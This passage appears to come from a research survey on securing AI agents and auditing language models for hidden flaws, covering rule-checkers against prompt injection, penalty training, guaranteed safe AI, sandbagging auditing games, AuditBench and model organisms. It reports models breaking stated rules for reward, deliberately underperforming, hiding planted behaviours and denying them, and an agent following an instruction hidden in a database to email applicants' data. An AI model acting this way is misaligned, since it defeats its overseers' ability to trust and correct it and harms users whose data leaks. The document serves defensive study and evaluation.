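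Two other tests show drawbacks that a completion rate can miss. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule-checker that blocked 523 of 588 AgentDojo attacks and permitted every necessary call in 91 of the 97 harmless tasks. However, the researchers replayed the benchmark's list of correct calls instead of running an agent. A live agent might make different calls that the rules would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts how often an agent needs a human to step in. It compared two systems with the same rules, and the one that completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%) needed 1.9 times as much human intervention.

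### Letting a language model write the rules

An office assistant might receive thousands of different requests, and nobody can write a separate list of allowed actions for each by hand. In Progent, GPT-4o writes the initial rules from the user's request and the available tools, before the agent reads anything untrusted. These rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

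The first set is sometimes too narrow. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, nobody knows which tools it will need until it has opened the email. GPT-4o then proposes new rules, but an attacker's instructions can arrive in the same way. Progent therefore compares the calls allowed by the old rules, A(P), with those allowed by the new ones, A(P′). If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

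the new rules allow nothing extra, and Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve the change. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so a misled language model can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

In the main test, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved expansions therefore stopped no attacks, and the 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But a reviewer in a security experiment expects attacks, and may be more alert than an office worker who has already approved many requests that day.

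Results on a second benchmark, ASB, come close to measuring the effect of privileged knowledge. GPT-4o's rules reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues believe even people would struggle to tell them apart "without the prior knowledge of which tool calls are trusted". They then wrote rules by hand with "additional human insights", and the rate fell to 0%. A company that keeps a register of approved tools would know which tools to trust, but a person who installs tools from the internet might not.

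Wang and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules. For the code and household tests, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested it on the rest.

| Test | Result with o1's rules | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Stopped 87.26% of risky programs | Protected only the system files named in the examples |
| Household robot | Caught 70.96% of unsafe actions; 95.56% of the actions it blocked were unsafe | Banned all pouring, including watering a plant |
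| Driving | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios | Applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane |

Some of o1's rules were too narrow, and others were too broad. A stronger model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, because doing so takes only common knowledge, such as the fact that houseplants need water. But no model can work out from common knowledge which colleagues may see a particular budget file.

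### ShieldAgent and the benchmark built with it

Companies and governments have already written many of their rules, but in ordinary prose. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to turn documents such as the EU's AI Act and the handbook of GitLab, a software company, into logical rules. One example is

(confidential data ∧ ¬authorised user) → ¬delete data,

meaning that an unauthorised user must not delete confidential data. When a web-browsing agent is about to act, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules and uses language models and other tools to establish the facts, such as whether the data are confidential. It gives each rule a weight, because some extracted rules are inaccurate. It then calculates how well the situation fits the rules with the action and without it. If the action lowers the score by more than a set tolerance, ShieldAgent labels it unsafe.

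Chen and colleagues also built the benchmark, because existing ones lacked recordings of agents with labels for the rules they broke. It has 3,110 recordings, half safe and half unsafe. To make the unsafe ones, they attacked an agent until it violated at least one of the extracted rules. The benchmark therefore contains no harm that the extraction overlooked, so if GPT-4o missed a paragraph of the handbook, the rules in it would be missing from both the method and the test. People checked the labels of all recordings, but that can't add a type of violation that nobody tried to produce; it can only correct wrong labels.

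The comparison with other methods is fairer than this might suggest, because all of them received the same rules. ShieldAgent's average accuracy was about 91%, compared with 83% for GuardAgent, the best alternative. On three benchmarks by other teams, its lead over the next-best method was 7.1, 3.8 and 8.5 percentage points. If building the benchmark had given ShieldAgent a large advantage, its lead should have shrunk more on these three. However, the outside benchmarks supplied only instructions, so Chen and colleagues had to add the rules and recordings. They also write in a table caption that the AgentHarm numbers "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1. They give no reason there, but the change is too small to affect the ranking.

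ShieldAgent did less well at guiding a working agent than at judging recordings. It raised the share of completed GitLab tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 22.8% to 50.7%. On a map website, the share rose from 67.9% to 80.5%. No other method achieved improvements as large.

### Training a model to stay within checked boundaries

Developers can also train the language model itself to respect limits. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In one type of task, the agent processes jobs using local computing power and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the software lets the agent exceed it, which gets more work done and earns more reward. Shen kept only tasks in which the agent could reach the goal within the rules but could earn more reward by breaking them.

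A program checks the full history of each attempt, so a violation counts even if the agent later corrects it. This plays the same role as the cost signal in a robot simulator. Shen trained one version of the model on the task reward alone, and another on

reward − λ·I,

where I is 1 if the agent broke any rule and 0 otherwise. If the best permitted plan earns 0.7 and the best forbidden one earns 1.0, any λ above 0.3 makes the permitted plan the better choice. Shen set λ to 1.

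| Outcome on the service-request task | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule (tight allowance) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task without breaking a rule (tight allowance) | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of possible work done (generous allowance) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained with the penalty still used the extra requests when the instructions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to make few requests. Training on reward alone can be harmful even if most tasks offer no incentive to cheat. In another experiment, breaking the rules increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 training updates, the model broke the rules to gain reward in 97.9% of attempts.

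Some of this learning carried over to rules that the model had not met in training. In one set of tasks, the agent had to publish a piece of work with valid test evidence, and the owner changed the evidence requirements partway through. The model trained on reward alone completed the task without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, and the model trained with the penalty did so in 89.1%. In a harder version, where the approval created new requirements, the rates were 27.1% and 62.5%. A separate pair of models was trained on software-repair tasks and then tested on allocating limited resources. The penalty reduced profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4%.

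These comparisons exaggerate how much caution the model gained, because training on reward alone had taught the other version to break rules. In the table, the penalty raised rule-abiding completion by 67 points compared with that version but by only 19 compared with the original model. All of the new tasks were also made with Shen's own methods, with stated requirements and a program that could detect each violation. The results are therefore evidence of transfer between stated, checkable rules, but not that the model would respect a limit nobody had mentioned, such as not breaking the vase. Shen also notes that the tasks are deliberately simple and that the effect of a larger model is untested.

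### Guaranteed safe AI

Rules on tool calls apply to one action at a time and say nothing about its consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result might be a bound such as

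P(the system violates S | the world behaves as W describes) ≤ ε,

where S is the specification, W the world model and ε a very small number.

One premise of the proposal is that testing is not enough, because tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test. Engineers in fields such as aviation don't rely on a good test record alone, and the proposal would set a comparable standard where an AI failure could be catastrophic. The other main premise is that AI can do much of the hard work of writing a detailed model and a long proof. A small, trusted program can check the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.

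CaMeLoT gives a small-scale idea of how the parts fit together. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program that CaMeL's first model writes into a diagram of states and possible next steps. A rule for the budget file might read

AG(send email → recipient trusted),

where AG means "at every step of every possible run". A standard verification program then checks every path through the diagram before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, the language model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. This method could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules in advance. Most of the others depend on facts that the plan doesn't contain, such as who can read a shared file at the moment the agent sends it.

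Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that nobody can write the world model or the specification for an open-ended setting. For an email assistant, the world model would have to predict how people respond to messages. The specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof, although people disagree about what is harmful and often recognise harm only after it has happened. A language model could draft both, but someone would still have to judge whether they were right.

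Defenders reply that the model can be incomplete because it can allow for a wide range of possible behaviour. A drone's model, for example, can allow for stronger winds than the drone will ever face. AI systems can propose models for human experts to examine, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system if events stop matching the model's predictions. Developers can also start with settings that engineers already know how to model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million to develop this approach for uses such as managing electricity grids.

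This reply is convincing for an electricity grid, where the physics is known and engineers can say what counts as a failure. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant. If the world model had to account for everything a stranger might do with an email, the assistant could send almost no emails, and CaMeL's far simpler rules already rejected at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks. Handing control to a backup system works only if the monitor notices the problem in time, and an agent can't recall a file after sending it.

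AI systems have become much better at mathematics since 2024, and in 2026 they produced long proofs that a computer could check line by line. This weakens the objection that the proposal's proofs would take too much expert labour. Proofs that need less labour also let designers use more detailed models and so reduce excessive safety margins. The gains should be largest in software, where the program being verified is already a formal object. But a proof about a model doesn't show that the model fits the world. For example, a proof that a car stops in 25 metres doesn't guarantee that distance on a wet road if the model assumes dry brakes.

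Peters-Gill and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in CaMeL. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a chat service. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and sent the email. CaMeL's guarantee held for each agent separately, but it relied on the assumption that an agent's instructions come from somebody trustworthy. A more powerful theorem-prover working from the same assumption would not have found the fault. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by passing untrusted data between agents through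 a separate channel, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

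## How much does access to a model's internals help an auditor?

Alignment auditing is the search for a language model's hidden tendencies, such as flattering users, inventing sources or favouring one country's interests. Rules on tool calls can stop an assistant from emailing a file to a stranger, but they don't reveal these tendencies. White-box access should help an auditor when a model's answers are misleading, because the auditor can also examine the activations behind them. Researchers have tested this by planting flaws in models and counting how often auditors find them.

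### What the tools do

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a series of layers. After each layer, the token's activation is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which average 3 and 2 when the model answers honestly and 1 and 3 when it answers dishonestly. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of −2 and 1, the honest average scores −4 and the dishonest average scores 1, so a threshold between the two separates them. A steering vector changes the activation instead of scoring it. Researchers subtract the dishonest average from the honest one, which gives v = (2, −1), and add a multiple of this to the activations while the model is writing:

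h′ = h + α·v.

With a strength α of 0.5, the dishonest average moves from (1, 3) to (2, 2.5), halfway to the honest average. This shift is meant to make the model's answers more honest too.

To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This can reveal a word that scored highly at that layer but no longer did by the final one.

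A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list it has learned. Each feature gets a short description, such as "AI regulation", based on the texts that activate it most. An activation oracle is a language model trained to give answers in ordinary sentences to questions about activations.

| Tool | What it produces | What the auditor needs |
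|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property, such as dishonesty | Activations and labelled examples |
| Logit lens | Likely tokens at an earlier layer | Activations and the model's output matrix |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Activations from a large amount of text, to train the autoencoder |
| Activation oracle | Answers in words | Activations and a second model trained to interpret them |
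| Steering vector | Altered answers | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

### The first auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model, called a model organism, and a second group, the auditors, tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The first group knows the flaw, so it can score the auditors' answers.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in March 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these while hiding the reason. Three of four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report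 in *AuditBench* (2026).

Access to activations may have contributed little to the success of earlier audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) audited a version of the model used in those audits and reports that the earlier successes "crucially relied on training data access". One of the earlier audits, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used an AI agent in place of human teams. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating documents. An outside auditor who received the weights but not the training data could not build that autoencoder,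 only one like the second.

Another of their agents held hundreds of probing conversations with each target and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Extracting secret knowledge

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) directly compared white-box and black-box techniques. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The auditor, a small language model, had to guess the secret.

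The most successful black-box techniques control where the model starts writing. With prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to keep a secret as an assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as the user.

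| Target | Secret | What worked when the auditor asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word that the model hints at but never writes | Almost nothing |
| Side constraint | A coded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Prefilling and user sampling, with over 90% success |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Prefilling and user sampling, with over 90% success |

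On gender, a blind guess would be right half the time. White-box tools also beat a plain reading of the answer on the last two targets, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often leaves no trace in the activations. (An earlier version of their Taboo models had made white-box tools look unrealistically good because of how the models were trained.)

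The white-box tools worked better on ordinary conversations, because the secret affects the model's answers there. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in most settings, but this comparison did not include prefilling or user sampling.

The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. A list of tokens that includes "woman" is easy to interpret when the question is whether the user is a man or a woman, but it would be much harder to interpret if the auditor had to look for any kind of flaw.

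### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding which safeguards to apply. A model could undermine these tests by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Three were benign, and two sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The password provided the ground truth, because a model that scores much higher with it must have been underperforming without it. Some of the models, including benign ones, also had harmless odd habits, to test whether the auditors would mistake these for sandbagging.

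The auditors, a blue team of similar size, had neither the password nor any information about how the models were trained. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was benign. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model.

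| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the broader of the two sandbaggers. The rules rewarded confident answers, so their real beliefs were probably less extreme than these figures.

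Transcripts and prompting had misled the auditors, but the probe results for Cedar were evidence for the right answer. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The auditors saw this but didn't rely on it, because the probes had also given false alarms, some of them triggered by the harmless habits, and they couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting. Taylor and colleagues think that trusting the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. It would not have won the game, because the probe for Oak didn't work. The auditors discovered this when they prompted Oak to underperform and its scores didn't rise.

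Training helped more than this: the auditors trained models on a single correct answer from a test and measured how much the models' scores improved. Cedar's score improved sharply, which exposed it. But the benign Baobab also gained 10 percentage points on a science test, so the auditors kept suspecting it. They ran out of time to try this training on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

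In this game, being able to train the model helped the auditors more than being able to read its activations. The game involved only one team and two sandbagging models, so its result can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

Auditors do better when a model doesn't hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two benign models.

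### AuditBench

AuditBench, from February 2026, uses an AI agent as the auditor because human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. It has 56 target models, all based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

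Sheshadri and colleagues trained four target models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained every target not to admit to the behaviour. In the milder form of this training, the target imitated answers that revealed nothing. The stronger form also penalised confessions.

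The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

| Added to plain chat | Access | Success |
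|---|---|---|
| Text completion with scaffolding | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with scaffolding | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text without the usual markers of a conversation. In scaffolding, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results.

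The five white-box settings were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | White-box average compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point apart |
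| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Each row covers 14 targets, so the average effect over all 56 is within half a point of zero, but results differed widely between tools. In the first row, honesty steering was 11 points below plain chat, which means the other four settings averaged about 51%. Scaffolded text completion still reached 86.6% on the same targets.

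The best black-box tool also had uneven results. It scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two types of target trained on documents, probably in large part because raw text is close to the documents' format. Given its overall score of 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on the types trained on conversations. On the hardest type, in the last row, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Wang, Bau and Wallace found in *How to train your model organism* (2026) that the training recipe affects white-box results elsewhere too.

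The winning "black-box" tools also need more access than that label suggests. They don't need weights or activations, but the auditor has to control the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Cywiński and colleagues call sampling from a partly written user turn a non-standard form of access. An auditor with only a chat window would be limited to the plain-chat setting, where the result was 35.5%. Raw text access might therefore be more useful to an outside auditor than activations, and a developer can grant it without revealing the weights.

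Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to identify it, so the scores measure how well an auditor can name a flaw that is known to exist. They don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound model, which was the blue team's most common mistake in the sandbagging game.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without the agent. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

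Part of the gap comes from the judge's privileged knowledge. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder listed features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knows about the cheating will see the connection at once. The agent saw the same features but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not test for the cheating.

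Agents also neglected or misused useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often started the answer with words the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Scaffolding helps by taking these choices away from the agent.

Other tools misled the agents. Targets under honesty steering often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their limited time on these. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of the agents that read the reports used their questions to test ideas from them.

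### Did the development models count?

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 target models for developing the tools, including choosing settings such as the strength of the steering vectors and how much of the autoencoder's output to filter out. The 12 models covered six behaviours, each taught through both conversations and documents, and all had the milder training against confession. If these models also count towards the final scores, tuning has let some privileged knowledge into the results.

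The results do appear to include the development models. Plain chat identified the animal-welfare behaviour, one of the six, in 60 of 64 runs. Only four targets have that behaviour, with 16 runs each, so the 64 runs must include the two development models. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues also describe the key results as covering all 56 models.

The 12 development models make up 21% of the benchmark. Each of the two groups with milder training has 6 among its 14 targets, and the other groups have none. White-box tools clearly helped in only one group, which is one of these two. Tuning can't fully explain that gain, since the other milder group has just as many development models and showed no such gain. Tuning may also have favoured black-box tools over plain chat.

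The best-known success for sparse autoencoders in AuditBench also comes from a development model, one that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. An appendix gives the results for every target and tool, so anyone could recalculate the averages for the other 44 targets.

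### Better tools and stronger investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues think that further work on the tools would probably improve the agent's results and that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. In their experiments, scaffolding raised text completion from about 35% to 58%, which supports the first point.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the white-box tools less scaffolding. They filtered the output, but the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools returned results only from 50 fixed, general prompts, and the agent could not run them on a conversation of its choice. A bias that appears only in discussions of Russian foreign policy may leave no trace when the prompt is about something else. The agent could suggest a topic to the scaffolded black-box tools and get up to 100 prompts about it. AuditBench therefore doesn't show how well white-box tools would do if the agent could choose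 the prompts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did let the agent aim a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model, V, describes an activation in words, and another, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

so a description earns a better score if it preserves more of the activation h. They gave the tool to an agent auditing the reward-pleasing model. The agent could not see the target's training data. It found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% without the new tool, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

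This is the clearest case of activations helping an auditor without the training data. But the researchers already knew a lot about the target. They trained the tool on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer didn't help, so the choice of layer can't explain why the new tool did better.

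Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 hand-graded reports. The correction was reasonable, but it could only help agents with white-box tools. Access to training data was still very powerful. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, it often found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing.

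A stronger investigator might make better use of such tools, but it might also need them less. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer facts such as a writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Using a stronger model to read the text would be less reliable for auditing a frontier model, because there may be no stronger model.

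In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested strong investigators on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The investigator saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

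With Opus 4.8 as the investigator, none of these tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

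This suggests that stronger investigators may not be enough, at least for questions about causes. It is weaker evidence about hidden behaviours, where the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can use the target model doesn't need a prediction. An auditor with black-box access could make the edit, run the new prompt 30 times and count the results.

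## Do models with planted behaviour make white-box tools look better than they are?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. If those texts all cover the same topic, the training can shift the model's activations even on unrelated text. A white-box tool that detects this shift may find the flaw far more easily than it would if the flaw had developed during ordinary training.

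### How narrow training leaves a readable trace

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the shift with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It needs two copies of the model, one from before the fine-tuning and one from after. Both copies process the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, the method takes the activations at the middle layer and averages the difference over all the texts:

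δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and fine-tuning on cake recipes changed them by (0.6, 0.2) on a news story, (0.4, −0.3) on a football report and (0.5, 0.1) on a poem. The average change is (0.5, 0). The changes to the second number cancel out, but the first number rises by about 0.5 whatever the text is about. This constant shift probably reflects what the fine-tuning texts had in common.

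The method turns δ into words in two ways. It can insert δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and record the words the model outputs. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". It can also use δ as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model writes. When steered this way, a model that had acquired a preference for cats wrote about coffee for cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

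Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, and others had a secret word or a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent had to work out what each model had been trained on, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic.

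| What the agent received | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers to 20 prompts | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| The same, plus the results from δ | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| The same, plus the results from δ | 5 | 91% | 30% |

The trace alone therefore helped more than 50 extra prompts did. But the chat-only agent couldn't use prefilling or text completion, the kind of black-box technique that did best in AuditBench. The comparison shows that the trace is easy to read, but not that white-box tools beat the best black-box ones.

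Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of training when they applied the method to models that had been through broad chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning for a specialist field left a weaker trace than the planted behaviours did. A tool that relies on such traces could therefore score 91% on model organisms and still miss a flaw that a model picked up during chat training.

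### Why the shift is constant

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict the texts slightly better by always being ready for cakes, and the training never penalises it for doing this on other subjects. They tested the idea by removing the shift. In each activation of the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part that lies along δ with the original model's value:

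h′ = P·h_before + (I − P)·h_after, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. In the example above, this would restore the original first number and leave the second unchanged.

All three models in this test became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, so the shift had been helping them predict those texts. Two also became better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing other directions in that model harmed its predictions about as much.

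This explanation suggests mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data as a remedy. Adding just 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about false facts made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. But the extra text also made the false facts harder to learn. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 unrelated documents reduced the trace to the original model's level but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from planting a weaker behaviour.

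### The Taboo models

The Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, had a similar problem. The word never appears in their training data, but all 300 conversations in the main dataset are about it. Cywiński and colleagues warned that so few examples could leave artificial biases in the activations and make white-box tools "unrealistically effective", so they added ten times as much unrelated chat.

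Other researchers have used Taboo models to demonstrate new tools, including activation oracles, so a fault in how the models were trained can affect results well beyond the original study. Such a fault can also make black-box tools look better than they are. Six of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues tested were Taboo models, and the chat-only agents did very well on these because the models openly revealed that they had learned a guessing game.

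### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. From two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, they trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless behaviours. These were repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

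Six of the seven training methods add a fine-tuning step to a finished model. The training data is either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, invented documents that convey it indirectly, or pairs of answers where only one shows it. Training on pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Each kind of data is used both on its own and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

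The seventh method has no separate training step. OLMo's developers have published its training data, which include about 378,000 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues changed or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of these, then reran the whole preference-training stage. For the Italian-food behaviour, they changed about 1.2% of the pairs. The model trained on pure documents learned the same behaviour from only 224 documents.

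The researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until the methods produced each behaviour about equally often on 435 test prompts. Most OLMo models were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The researchers also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that an investigator reading ordinary answers would mostly miss it.

The table shows the share of the logit lens's probability that fell on words related to the behaviour in the OLMo models. Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens to the difference between activations before and after training. Each figure is the highest of three layers.

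| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, integrated | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, separate, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, separate, pure | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, pure | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | Left out |
| Documents, pure | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

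(Szablewski and colleagues left out two submarine models because their ordinary answers gave the behaviour away.)

For submarines, the highest score is 20 times the lowest. But the integrated model, which scored lowest, brought up submarines slightly more often than the model that scored highest (80.5% versus 75.2% of military prompts). The ranking of the methods also changes with the behaviour. Documents gave the most readable cake models and some of the least readable Italian-food models. Many of the small figures, including the 2.4% for integrated Italian food, are no higher than chance matches would produce. At the layer that 2.4% comes from, none of the Italian-food results rose above the noise.

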